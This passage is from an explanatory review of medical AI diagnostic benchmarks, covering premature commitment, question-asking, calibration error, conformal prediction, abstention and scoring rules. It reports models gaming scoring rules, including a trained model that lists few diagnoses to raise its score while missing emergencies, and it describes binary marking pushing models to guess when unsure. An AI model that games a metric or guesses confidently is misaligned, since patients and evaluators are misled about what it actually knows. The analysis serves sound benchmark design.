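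The sufficiency point is a strict standard. If a wrong label does little harm, a doctor may reasonably commit at 90% certainty, before ruling out every alternative, and this benchmark would count that as too early. But the models were instructed in the prompt to wait until only one diagnosis was left, and many of the early answers were far below 90% certainty. Qwen3 8B was right 10.9% of the time, about the same as picking one of the ten diagnoses at random.

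To measure the harm, Feng and colleagues retested each model on the cases it had answered early, blocking any answer before the sufficiency point. Accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. No clinic could use such a block, because it requires knowing in advance which finding will be decisive. In a more practical version, the model checks its proposed diagnosis in a separate step, quoting the findings that support it over its rivals and drawing on a library of earlier cases. This also raised accuracy in all five models tested.

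The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Kimi K2.6 answered early in 17.0% of cases in the main comparison, but in 49.6% when it served as the unaided baseline for the later experiment on the same benchmark. Shuffling the findings that came before the sufficiency point also changed the final outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, so a staged test with only one fixed order partly measures whether that order happens to suit the model.

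### Which facts a model asks for

In a consultation, the doctor has to work out which fact is missing. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested this on 181 cases that the model could diagnose correctly from the full record. The model started with the patient's first complaint and made one request at a time in its own words. A program compared the words of the request with the record and returned at most one fact. (The paper's main text names the model as GPT-5.5, but its appendix, which gives the details, says DeepSeek V3.2.)

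For comparison, the same model received every fact in the record except the diagnosis and ranked the most useful ones. It reached the right diagnosis in 73.5% of cases when given the three top-ranked facts, but in 33.1% after making three requests of its own.

The ranking had an unfair advantage, because it is easier to see that a positive biopsy is useful than to guess that a biopsy would be positive. Ling therefore treats the ranking as a reference point, not as something a doctor could match. Even so, a quarter of the model's requests returned a fact it already had, and another 16% returned nothing. In 64.6% of cases, the model failed to get the top-ranked fact in six requests.

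In a set of 33 cases, Ling looked at points where the diagnosis was wrong and added either the top-ranked missing fact or another unseen fact from the same record. The top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis more often, by an average of 38.8 percentage points.

One patient was a 22-year-old man whose ring finger had been painful and swollen for two days. The model asked about the swelling, requested blood tests and an X-ray, and diagnosed an infection. It never found out that he had hurt the finger pulling on someone's jersey, or that he couldn't bend the end joint. Those facts together point to a torn tendon, known as "jersey finger".

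However, some of the gap between 33.1% and 73.5% comes from the simulated patient rather than the model's choice of questions. The model's sixth request was about an injury, but the program found no match even though the record described one. When the model requested blood tests, the program returned a blood pressure reading.

Ling tried to separate the two by letting the model choose from a fixed menu of 103 topics. After three requests, accuracy on the 120 cases was 31.7% with either method. But the menu choices went through the same word-matching program. In a case of lupus, the model chose "skin examination" three times and the program returned nothing, although the record described a butterfly-shaped rash.

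Test designers have to choose between a list of hidden questions, as in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, and letting the model write its own. The list always returns the right answer but shows the model what the record contains. Free questions are more realistic, but the test depends on whether the simulated patient interprets them correctly. In the depression case, a model might ask, "Have you ever felt on top of the world for days?" A program that matches words could miss a record that says "elated, slept two hours a night", and the model would lose marks for a good question.

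### How a list of diagnoses came to fail 80% of the time

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) tested 21 models on 29 staged teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models had to give a differential diagnosis, then the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time but reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time.

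The paper's own wording is milder, describing failure rates for the differential as "often exceeding 0.80". The definition of failure matters even more, because the failure rate is the share of questions "not answered fully correctly". Each question requires selecting all the options that apply. Medical students matched each model's written answer to those options and scored it by exact set match, so an answer with one missing or extra option did not get full credit.

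That rule is very hard to satisfy with a long list. Suppose a question has ten possible diagnoses, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all ten right only about 20% of the time, an 80% failure rate, though a doctor might find most of its lists useful. A final diagnosis probably has fewer correct options, which makes the rule easier to satisfy.

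Other figures in the paper suggest that most of the failed lists were partly right. Average accuracy across all question types was between 81% and 90%. In a statistical model of the results, accuracy on differentials was about 21 percentage points lower than on final diagnoses. That is still a weakness, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between the two failure rates, presumably because the accuracy figures give partial credit.

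Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. The failure rate can't establish that, because a list counts as a failure whether it has one diagnosis too many or one too few. In *MENTALBENCH*, models made both mistakes. Counting omitted and added diagnoses separately would show which mistake was more common in Rao and colleagues' study.

The study has other limits. The models all date from 2025 or earlier and ran with their optional reasoning settings off. No doctors answered the same questions, so nobody knows how often they would have matched the whole list. The models received the next batch of findings regardless of their previous answers, so the high score for final diagnoses doesn't show that they could have reached those diagnoses on their own.

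### When the diagnosis was not yet knowable

A staged case usually comes from a finished record, and the easiest reference answer is the final diagnosis, but the early stages may not contain enough information to reach it. Suppose the depressed patient turns out to have bipolar I disorder, but the first stage mentions only low mood and guilt. A model that names bipolar disorder at that stage is guessing, yet a test based on the final diagnosis would reward it.

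In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is in real records. They collected 154,834 emergency department visits that ended in hospital admission and limited the evidence to what was on record at admission. As reference answers, they used the diagnoses coded for the emergency visit, which are closer to that moment than those coded at discharge. A language model then checked each of the 242,729 diagnoses against the early evidence.

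| Support at admission | Share of diagnoses | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 32.7% | A test result, scan report or vital sign directly points to it |
| Partly supported | 37.0% | Only indirect signs, such as a related home medication |
| Unsupported | 30.4% | It depends on later results or on another hospital's records |

Nearly a third of the diagnoses therefore could not be derived from the evidence the models would see, even though doctors had recorded them for that same visit. Li and colleagues based their main score only on diagnoses that the evidence supported. Four clinicians rechecked the labels, and the models' ranking stayed the same under a stricter standard that required human confirmation.

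Even with unknowable diagnoses removed, a model can lose marks for a reasonable suspicion. A doctor may rightly suspect a blood clot in the lung, order a scan and rule it out. The billing record then won't include the clot, so a model that suggests it at admission loses marks. GPT-5.5 found 77% of the supported diagnoses, but only 27% of the diagnoses it listed matched one. A clinician who worked from the same records on 1,000 visits found 68%, and 20% of the clinician's listed diagnoses matched. The clinician listed 2.6 diagnoses per patient on average, while the reference had about 1.4.

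A model can learn to avoid this penalty by listing few diagnoses. Li and colleagues trained a small model on their data, and it learned to give about 1.2 diagnoses per patient, which gave it the best overall score. On six emergencies, including heart attack, sepsis and stroke, it identified only 54% of the recorded cases, compared with 78% for the clinician. Most of the shortfall came from patients whose diagnosis had not yet been confirmed at admission. Li and colleagues suggest letting models mark a diagnosis as suspected pending confirmation and giving credit for it. This label would work much like "provisional" in a psychiatric record.

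### Flaws in the synthetic patients

Synthetic cases avoid the gaps in hospital records but have other problems. Cortico Health Technologies, which makes clinical software, built the safety benchmark *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) on DDXPlus to test whether models recognise patients who need more than routine care. An earlier version based the urgency of each case on the single severity score assigned to each condition in DDXPlus. Clinicians then noticed that many answers marked as failures looked reasonable.

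The company audited 150 cases against a new reference, which gave a firm answer for 142. The old urgency labels differed from it on 37 of those. The single severity score caused 25 of the differences. For example, someone with anaemia and black stools who takes a blood thinner may be bleeding internally, but the case had the same harmless label as ordinary anaemia. Some other differences came from errors in turning the data into text, such as jaundice that appeared as a "yellow skin lesion". Two AI reviewers wrote the new reference, and the company's staff settled their disagreements. Clinicians are still checking it.

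The audit examined urgency, not diagnosis, so it doesn't show that the diagnoses in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* were wrong, but some of the flaws it found probably affect diagnosis too. According to Cortico Health Technologies, nobody can identify Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, from a DDXPlus patient's history, because the data include no record of exposure. Early HIV infection has a similar problem. The 50 patients in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* cover all 49 conditions, including these two. For patients with either condition, asking for more information after seeing the whole record may have been the right choice.

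Cortico Health Technologies now sets aside cases whose right answer can't be determined from the patient's history. One group has anaemia with faintness or breathlessness, where the urgency depends on a blood count that the record doesn't contain. Setting these cases aside makes the urgency score fairer but the test easier. Measured against the reference in the audit, 27.0% of model answers were unsafe on the set-aside cases, compared with 14.8% on the others. The anaemia cases are some of the most useful in the collection for a test of withholding, because the deciding fact, the blood count, is missing and the right response is to ask for it.

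### A reference answer for every stage

Case writers can avoid hindsight by writing a separate reference answer for each stage, based only on the evidence revealed so far. The depression case could have two endings, one with a diagnosis and one without, so that a model doesn't learn that more evidence always leads to a diagnosis.

| Evidence revealed | Reference answer at that stage |
|---|---|
| Four depressive symptoms for five months | Ask about past mania and the remaining depressive symptoms |
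| The patient adds that "sometimes my head races" | Keep major depression and bipolar disorder open, and ask how long these spells last and what happens during them |
| Ending 1: two years ago, with no drug or illness to explain it, the patient was elated for ten days, barely slept and went into hospital | Commit to bipolar I disorder |
| Ending 2: the patient can't remember, and there are no relatives or old records to consult | Defer to a psychiatrist, with both diagnoses still listed |

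At every stage, the reply should also address the thoughts of death. Clinicians who don't know the ending should write the reference answers, since someone who has read about the hospital stay may find hints of mania in the first few lines. The second ending also provides a case where deferring is known to be correct, which none of the studies above includes.

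## Measuring whether a model's confidence matches the evidence

In the decision analysis of the depression case, the model should name a diagnosis only if that diagnosis has more than an 80% chance of being right. Applying that rule requires a probability for each diagnosis. An ordinary statistical classifier produces one directly, but a language model only produces probabilities for the next word. Researchers can estimate the probability of a diagnosis in three indirect ways, which can give different results for the same patient.

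### Three ways to get a probability

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read its next-word probabilities. In a multiple-choice question, the researcher looks up the probability the model assigns to each answer letter just before it writes one. If major depressive disorder is option B and bipolar I disorder is option C, the model might assign 58% to "B" and 39% to "C".

These numbers measure how likely the model is to write each letter, and that likelihood also depends on the answer format. *MENTALBENCH* lets a model choose several letters, so a model about to answer "B, C" could give "B" almost 100% as the first letter. That would look like certainty about depression, even though the full answer includes both diagnoses. If the model reasons in writing first, the letter only repeats a conclusion already in the text, and its probability again approaches 100%. Some companies also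 withhold these numbers. OpenAI doesn't release them for its reasoning models, according to *Knowing When to Abstain*.

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model, but the percentage is generated as text and may not come from a calculation. Two separate questions might produce 80% for major depression and 60% for bipolar I disorder, although the patient can't have both. The question also needs to specify what the percentage refers to, because a model could reasonably be 95% confident that the patient has one of the two disorders and only 60% confident that it is depression. It is safer to ask for a percentage for each named diagnosis and for "something else", and to require a total of 100%.

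Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If a model answers "depression" 14 times out of 20 and "bipolar disorder" 6 times, its estimated confidence is 70% for depression and 30% for bipolar disorder. The count measures how consistently the model answers, so a model that rates depression at only 60% could still choose it all 20 times.

Some researchers condense the probabilities into a single score. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of where in the brain epileptic seizures begin, calculated confidence as 1 minus the normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options. For a 60–40 split between depression and bipolar disorder, this confidence score is 0.03. If the question also lists two unrelated disorders and the model gives them 0%, the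 score rises to 0.51, although the split between depression and bipolar disorder is the same.

### Calculating the calibration error

Whichever method produced the probabilities, researchers check them against what turned out to be true. They group the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

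ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model names one diagnosis in each of 200 cases and states its confidence. In 40 of them, the evidence leaves two diagnoses equally likely, and doctors establish the right one only later.

| Average stated confidence | Right, all 200 cases | Right, 160 clear cases | Right, 40 ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
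| 55% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 75% | 42 of 60 (70%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 95% | 111 of 120 (92.5%) | 103 of 104 (99%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| ECE | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.31 |

Across all 200 cases, the gaps are 5, 5 and 2.5 percentage points. The bins hold 10%, 30% and 60% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.5 points, or 0.035. The ECE is this low partly because opposite errors cancel within each bin. The model is slightly underconfident on the clear cases and badly overconfident on the ambiguous ones. On 16 of the 40 ambiguous cases, its stated confidence is about 95%, well above the 80% needed to commit, and half of those answers are wrong.

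A benchmark should report calibration error separately for ambiguous cases. It also needs enough of these cases, because a bin of four answers gives a very imprecise estimate of accuracy.

### Stated confidence on exam questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question, then saw its own answer again and rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

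| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. The differences between specialties were larger than those between models. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Because specialties differ this much, Boie and colleagues warn that pooled figures can hide safety risks.

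Some of the error is noise. A perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% would still have an ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions, because the share it got right would rarely be exactly 90%. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too small to distinguish from noise. Every question also has one correct answer, so these figures don't measure how confident the models would be when the evidence supports two answers.

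### Next-word probabilities in 660 hospital patients

The pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before the next test result. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could provide this estimate, using the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and heart failure in 11%.

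The researchers turned each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph of text and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. They asked each model whether the patient had the disease and compared its next-word probabilities for "A. Yes" and "B. No". They also asked for the probability of disease as a percentage. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning classifier, on the original numbers.

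The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a patient without it. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. Next-word probabilities averaged 49.9 and stated percentages 50.9, so neither separated patients with the disease from those without it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) alone would have hidden this failure. For sepsis, next-word probabilities had an ECE of 0.07, slightly better than the trained classifier's 0.09. Yet they always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, regardless of the patient or disease. A constant estimate of about 33% looks fairly well calibrated for sepsis because 43% of patients had it. For heart failure, which 11% had, the ECE rose to 0.21 for Mistral and 0.25 for Llama.

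The stated percentages were also unstable. Llama's ECE for heart failure was 0.77, but it fell to 0.01 when the researchers added the patient's sex to the text. Sex alone can't justify such a large change in the probability of heart failure.

The comparison favoured the classifier trained on the raw numbers, because it had learned from other patients in the same group how common each disease was. The language models were given no examples, and the text listed measurements but not symptoms. But when the researchers trained another classifier on Mistral's internal representation of the same text, it reached an AUROC of 71.1 for sepsis, nearly as good as the first. The text therefore contained useful evidence that the models' own probabilities did not reflect.

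### What newer models have changed

Newer models can rank patients by risk much better than that. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, GPT-based models with no training on the patients predicted recovery after a brain haemorrhage about as well as an established risk score. Predicting recovery is a different task from choosing between two diagnoses.

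Progress on stated confidence is harder to judge. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested three older models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok, and found almost no correlation between certainty and accuracy. The models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. The exam results suggest improvement, since GPT-5's calibration error was half of GPT-4o's.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Gemini had a lower ECE than Claude (0.083 compared with 0.251). Claude did better on the Brier score, which also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. Underconfidence can cause this kind of reversal. For example, a model that is always right but states 75% confidence has an ECE of 0.25.

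Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small models to state better-calibrated confidence on questions about medical images. The method compares a model's answers with and without the image, and with intact and altered text, to check whether the model uses the image. The training cut their calibration error by at least 60% without lowering accuracy. The same idea could work for ambiguous cases if the training data included cases with and without the deciding fact.

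### Making a model ask when it is unsure

The team of Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London and MIT, saw a model report the same numeric confidence in its recommendation for a patient whose circumstances were outside its training as it did for a textbook case (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

As a remedy, the team proposes BODHI, a set of rules for how a model should respond when it is uncertain. Arslan, Benke and colleagues describe it in a March 2026 paper, *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*. According to MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*, the model first rates its own certainty. If its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, it can request a test or more history, or recommend a specialist. The *BODHI Framework* project page shows a grid of case complexity against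 model confidence, and the square determines whether the model proceeds, considers alternatives, asks for clarification or hands the case to a human expert.

On 200 difficult vignettes from HealthBench, the share of replies with an appropriate clarifying question rose with BODHI from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0% to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Overall response quality rose by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.2 for GPT-4o-mini.

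That is a large change in behaviour, but asking more often doesn't necessarily make a model better calibrated. The published results measure questions, hedging and quality, but not whether stated confidence matched accuracy. A model that asks in 97% of its replies might also ask when the diagnosis is already clear, so the test also needs resolved cases. The grid also depends on the model's rating of its own confidence. If the model rated itself 95% sure of major depression in the ambiguous case, the rules might never prompt it to ask about past mania. Lange notes that the team has tested BODHI only on vignettes.

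### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses earlier cases with known answers to turn the model's probabilities into a set of answers, rather than relying on those probabilities as they stand. The set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%.

Suppose a clinic has records of 19 earlier patients who each turned out to have either major depressive disorder or bipolar I disorder. For each patient, the researcher calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model gave the true diagnosis a low probability. The three highest scores are 0.59, 0.65 and 0.78.

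For a 90% target, the cut-off is the 18th-lowest of the 19 scores, which here is 0.65. If a new patient and the other 19 all come from the same population in the same way, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The chance that it is no higher than the cut-off is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90%. A score of 0.65 corresponds to a probability of 35%, so the set includes every diagnosis that the model rates at 35% or more.

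| Model's probabilities for a new patient | Set |
|---|---|
| Depression 60%, bipolar disorder 40% | Both |
| Depression 93%, bipolar disorder 7% | Depression |
| Depression 15%, bipolar disorder 85% | Bipolar disorder |

A more accurate model can produce an empty set. If its cut-off were 0.30, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 70% to be included, so the patient at 60–40 would get no diagnosis in the set. This would mean that neither diagnosis was likely enough to include, not that the patient had neither disorder, so a clinician should treat the case as unresolved.

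### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over many patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a clear diagnosis and 20 are ambiguous. If the set contains the right diagnosis for 79 of the clear cases and 11 of the ambiguous ones, it meets the target but is right for only 55% of the ambiguous cases, because a model that rates depression at 85% for such a patient leaves bipolar disorder out of the set. A separate cut-off for ambiguous cases would help, but the clinic would have to recognise those cases before it knew the diagnosis.

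The guarantee also fails if new patients differ from the earlier ones. A cut-off from a general practice may not work on a psychiatric ward, where bipolar disorder is more common. And the guarantee doesn't help a patient with bipolar II disorder if the only candidates are major depression and bipolar I disorder.

A model that always returned both diagnoses would meet the target, so researchers also report the average set size. A set with two diagnoses can mean that the case is ambiguous or that the model is weak.

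### GPT-4.1 never chose to abstain

MedAbstain, the benchmark in *Knowing When to Abstain*, combines conformal prediction with an option to abstain. It has 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question has four versions, which vary in whether they offer an option to abstain and whether they include the question's most important fact. GPT-4.1-mini chose and removed that fact. The researchers used 30% of the questions to set the cut-off for a 90% target and tested the models on the rest.

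GPT-4.1's abstention rate was zero in every condition, even when the key fact was missing, but its next-word probabilities showed more doubt without that fact. On MedQA, when the model answered directly and without examples, removing the fact raised the average size of its set from 1.94 to 2.65 answers.

The instructions probably explain part of this. The model was instructed that only one option was correct and that it should make its "best effort" to select it. The scoring also still counted the original answer as correct after the key fact was removed, so abstaining never earned credit for accuracy.

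Different instructions can produce very different behaviour. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option and told models that there might be no valid option and that wrong choices would be penalised. GPT-5 abstained on 88.4% of the questions in one dataset. GPT-4.1-nano never abstained in MedAbstain, but here it abstained on 54.5% of the altered questions whose original versions it had reliably answered. The two studies used different questions, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

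### Whether an option to abstain helps

*Knowing When to Abstain* concludes that giving models an option to abstain makes them more uncertain and leads to safer abstention, and that it has a much larger effect than removing facts. Guo and colleagues, however, found that including "I don't know" as an option could increase the number of wrong answers.

The two studies measured different things. A model can't abstain without an option to do so, so any use of that option raises the abstention rate. Adding the option can also automatically enlarge the answer sets. In the step-by-step runs on MedQA, GPT-4o-mini's sets contained all five answers without the option and all six with it, so the increase doesn't show any new doubt about the patient.

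MedAbstain's figures allow a more direct comparison. The table shows wrong answers to the MedQA questions that had the key fact removed, when models answered directly and without examples.

| Model | Wrong, no option to abstain | Wrong, with the option | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.9% | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 | 45.5% | 45.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 43.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.2% | 26.1% | 48.9% |

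The option to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers only for the model that used it often. GPT-4.1 gave more wrong answers with the option than without it, which fits the finding of Guo and colleagues. Qwen 2.5 7B abstained almost as readily on complete questions as on those with missing information. It abstained on 38.2% of the complete questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 54.3% to 38.1%.

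A small human check gave a similar result. Annotators thought a clinician would abstain on 38 of the questions with a missing fact and could answer 11 others. Qwen models abstained on only 5 of the 38, and on 2 of the 11.

### Checking whether confidence follows the evidence

The depression case is invented, so it has no later diagnosis to compare with the model's confidence. But a researcher can check how the model's probabilities change between versions of the case.

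The probability of bipolar I disorder should rise to nearly 100% when the record adds a full manic episode, and fall to nearly zero when a reliable history rules one out. It should hardly change when the record adds only a detail about the patient's appetite. A model whose confidence in depression stays at 90% across all these versions of the case is not using the evidence, even if it is well calibrated on exam questions.

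A model's probabilities should also be consistent with each other. In the earlier example, a yes to the question about past mania (a 42% chance) raised the probability of bipolar disorder to 86%, and a no (58%) lowered it to 7%. Weighted by those chances, the two probabilities average 40%, which was the probability before the question. If a model gives the same four figures but starts at 15%, its probabilities are inconsistent, and the researcher can detect this without knowing the diagnosis. Consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and only the later diagnoses of similar patients could show whether 40% is right.

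## Scoring single answers, differential lists and abstentions

A benchmark's scoring rule can change which reply scores best. The table scores four replies to the depression case, with major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder as the reference answer. The last column is based on a hypothetical in which doctors later settle the diagnosis, finding depression in 60% of such patients and bipolar disorder in 40%.

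| Reply | Exact set match | Jaccard overlap | F1 | List contains the final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Depression" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 on average |
| "Depression or bipolar disorder, and ask about past mania" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four options | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "Cannot say" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jaccard overlap is the number of diagnoses that the reply and the reference answer share, divided by the number that appear in either. F1 combines precision, the share of the named diagnoses that are right, with recall, the share of the reference answer that the reply names:

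F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

"Depression" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The list of all four options has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives the same F1.

The reply that asks about past mania gets full marks under every rule, but it would also get full marks without the question. "Cannot say" scores zero under every rule, the same as a reply that names only an unrelated disorder.

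### How a model can game each rule

Exact set match rewards a model that has learned how many diagnoses the test writer usually wants, such as two in every ambiguous case. It also penalises some good answers. A careful clinician might add bipolar II disorder to the list because the manic symptoms may have been mild and brief. That list would score 0 by exact set match, 0.67 by Jaccard overlap and 0.80 by F1.

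Overlap scores give partial credit for near misses, but they also give it to models that always list two disorders or always list one. Over an ambiguous case and one resolved twin, a model averages a Jaccard overlap of 0.75 if it always lists the pair, or if it always commits to one disorder and picks the right one in the resolved case. On the ambiguous cases in *MENTALBENCH*, GPT-5.1 scored 22.5% by exact set match but 0.72 by F1, only a little above the 0.67 it would have earned by naming one of the two correct disorders every time. Reporting precision and recall separately is more informative because it shows when the model left out candidates (low recall) and when it added too many (low precision).

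Giving credit to any list that contains the final diagnosis encourages long lists. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of diagnoses eligible for credit affects scores, using 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of each case, out of a typical 1,080. GPT-5 scored 42% when any diagnosis in a list of ten could earn credit, 14% when only the top three could, and 12% when only the top one could.

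The cases were published after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model probably had not memorized them. An automatic grader scored the lists, and Buckley and colleagues describe one of its generous scores as borderline. Still, most of the 42% came from diagnoses ranked fourth or lower, which suggests that a list of ten can earn credit by including the usual diagnoses for such cases.

Shorter lists reduce the problem, but crediting only the first diagnosis goes too far for an ambiguous case. A model that writes "depression, then bipolar disorder" would earn 0.60 on average, the same as if it had left out bipolar disorder.

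### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining is never the best strategy on such a test. An answer's average score equals its chance of being right, so even an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

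Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech checked ten popular benchmarks for language models. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that models trained to do well on these tests learn to guess when unsure, much as students do, and that adding a few tests for false statements will not outweigh the incentive to guess that all the other tests create.

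Taking points off for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a model is 60% sure that the patient has major depressive disorder.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Guess |
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 0 | Guess |
| 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |

A penalty can therefore be too small to matter. To find the right size, let p be the chance that the answer is right and k the points lost for an error. Answering earns p − (1 − p) × k on average. If the test writer wants models to answer only when they are more than t sure, the average score should be zero at p = t:

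t − (1 − t) × k = 0, so k = t/(1 − t)

A confidence target of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, a target of 75% needs 3, and a target of 90% needs 9. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.)

This is Chow's rule on a different scale. The 80% threshold from the earlier decision analysis corresponds to a penalty of 0.8/0.2 = 4 points. Giving 0.8 points for abstaining and deducting nothing for errors would rank models in the same order, but the headline scores would be very different. A model that always abstained would score 80% under this scheme, compared with 0 under the penalty scheme.

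Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence target in the instructions, so that the model can take the penalty for errors into account. Without a stated target, which model looks best may depend on how harsh the penalty is, and no model can adjust to it. With one, testers can repeat a question at different targets and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A model that is 60% sure of depression should answer when the target is 50% and abstain when it is 75% or 90%.

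The scheme sorts every reply into right, wrong or "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues themselves call a "false trichotomy". It has no category for a two-item list or a question. The decision analysis offers one way to score them. On the same scale, where a correct answer earns 1 point and deferring earns 0, committing to depression averages −1.0, asking about past mania averages 0.25, and a two-item list for a psychiatrist who will take the history anyway earns 0.9. These numbers depend on the losses assumed earlier, but they let a test score each kind of reply without treating them all as abstentions.

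Penalizing wrong answers also requires a final diagnosis to mark them against. A real patient may get one after months of follow-up, but an invented case never will. If the reference answer to an invented case is that neither disorder is established, any answer that commits to one is marked wrong, regardless of the model's 60% confidence.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A test can avoid forcing a choice by asking the model for a probability for each diagnosis. The scoring rule then has to give honest probabilities the highest average score. The most obvious rule, which scores the model by the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis, does not do this. If the true chances are 60% for depression and 40% for the other diagnosis, a model that reports those chances averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that exaggerates by giving depression 100% averages 0.60.

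The Brier score fixes this by squaring the errors. For each diagnosis, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not) from the stated probability, squares the difference and adds up the results. Lower is better. For a model that reports 60% depression and 40% bipolar disorder:

- If the patient has depression, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32.
- If the patient has bipolar disorder, it is (0.6 − 0)² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.72.
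- The average is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48.

A model that reports 100% depression scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.80. More generally, if the true chance of depression is p and the model reports q, the average score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The model can reduce only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The second term reflects how uncertain the case is.

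The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. Lower is again better, and the average is also lowest when the model reports the true chances. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat overconfidence, as the table shows for a case where the true chances are 60–40.

| Reported chances of depression and bipolar disorder | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
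|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.78 | 1.85 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.80 | Infinite |

With the logarithmic score, one error made with complete certainty ruins the average for the whole test. That may be appropriate where a missed diagnosis could kill, but a round number such as 0% in a model's answer often doesn't mean that a diagnosis is impossible. Testers can tell the model that the lowest allowed probability is 1%, or use the Brier score instead. Some papers calculate the Brier score from only one of two complementary outcomes, which halves every figure, so readers should check the formula before comparing results.

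Even a perfect forecaster gets 0.48 on this case, but it would score close to 0 on a clear one. A benchmark with more ambiguous cases will therefore produce worse Brier scores for every model, so reports should give separate scores for ambiguous and clear cases. The difference between 0.48 for the honest forecast and 0.56 for the 80–20 one is also hard to detect in a small sample, because each patient's score depends so heavily on which disorder they have.

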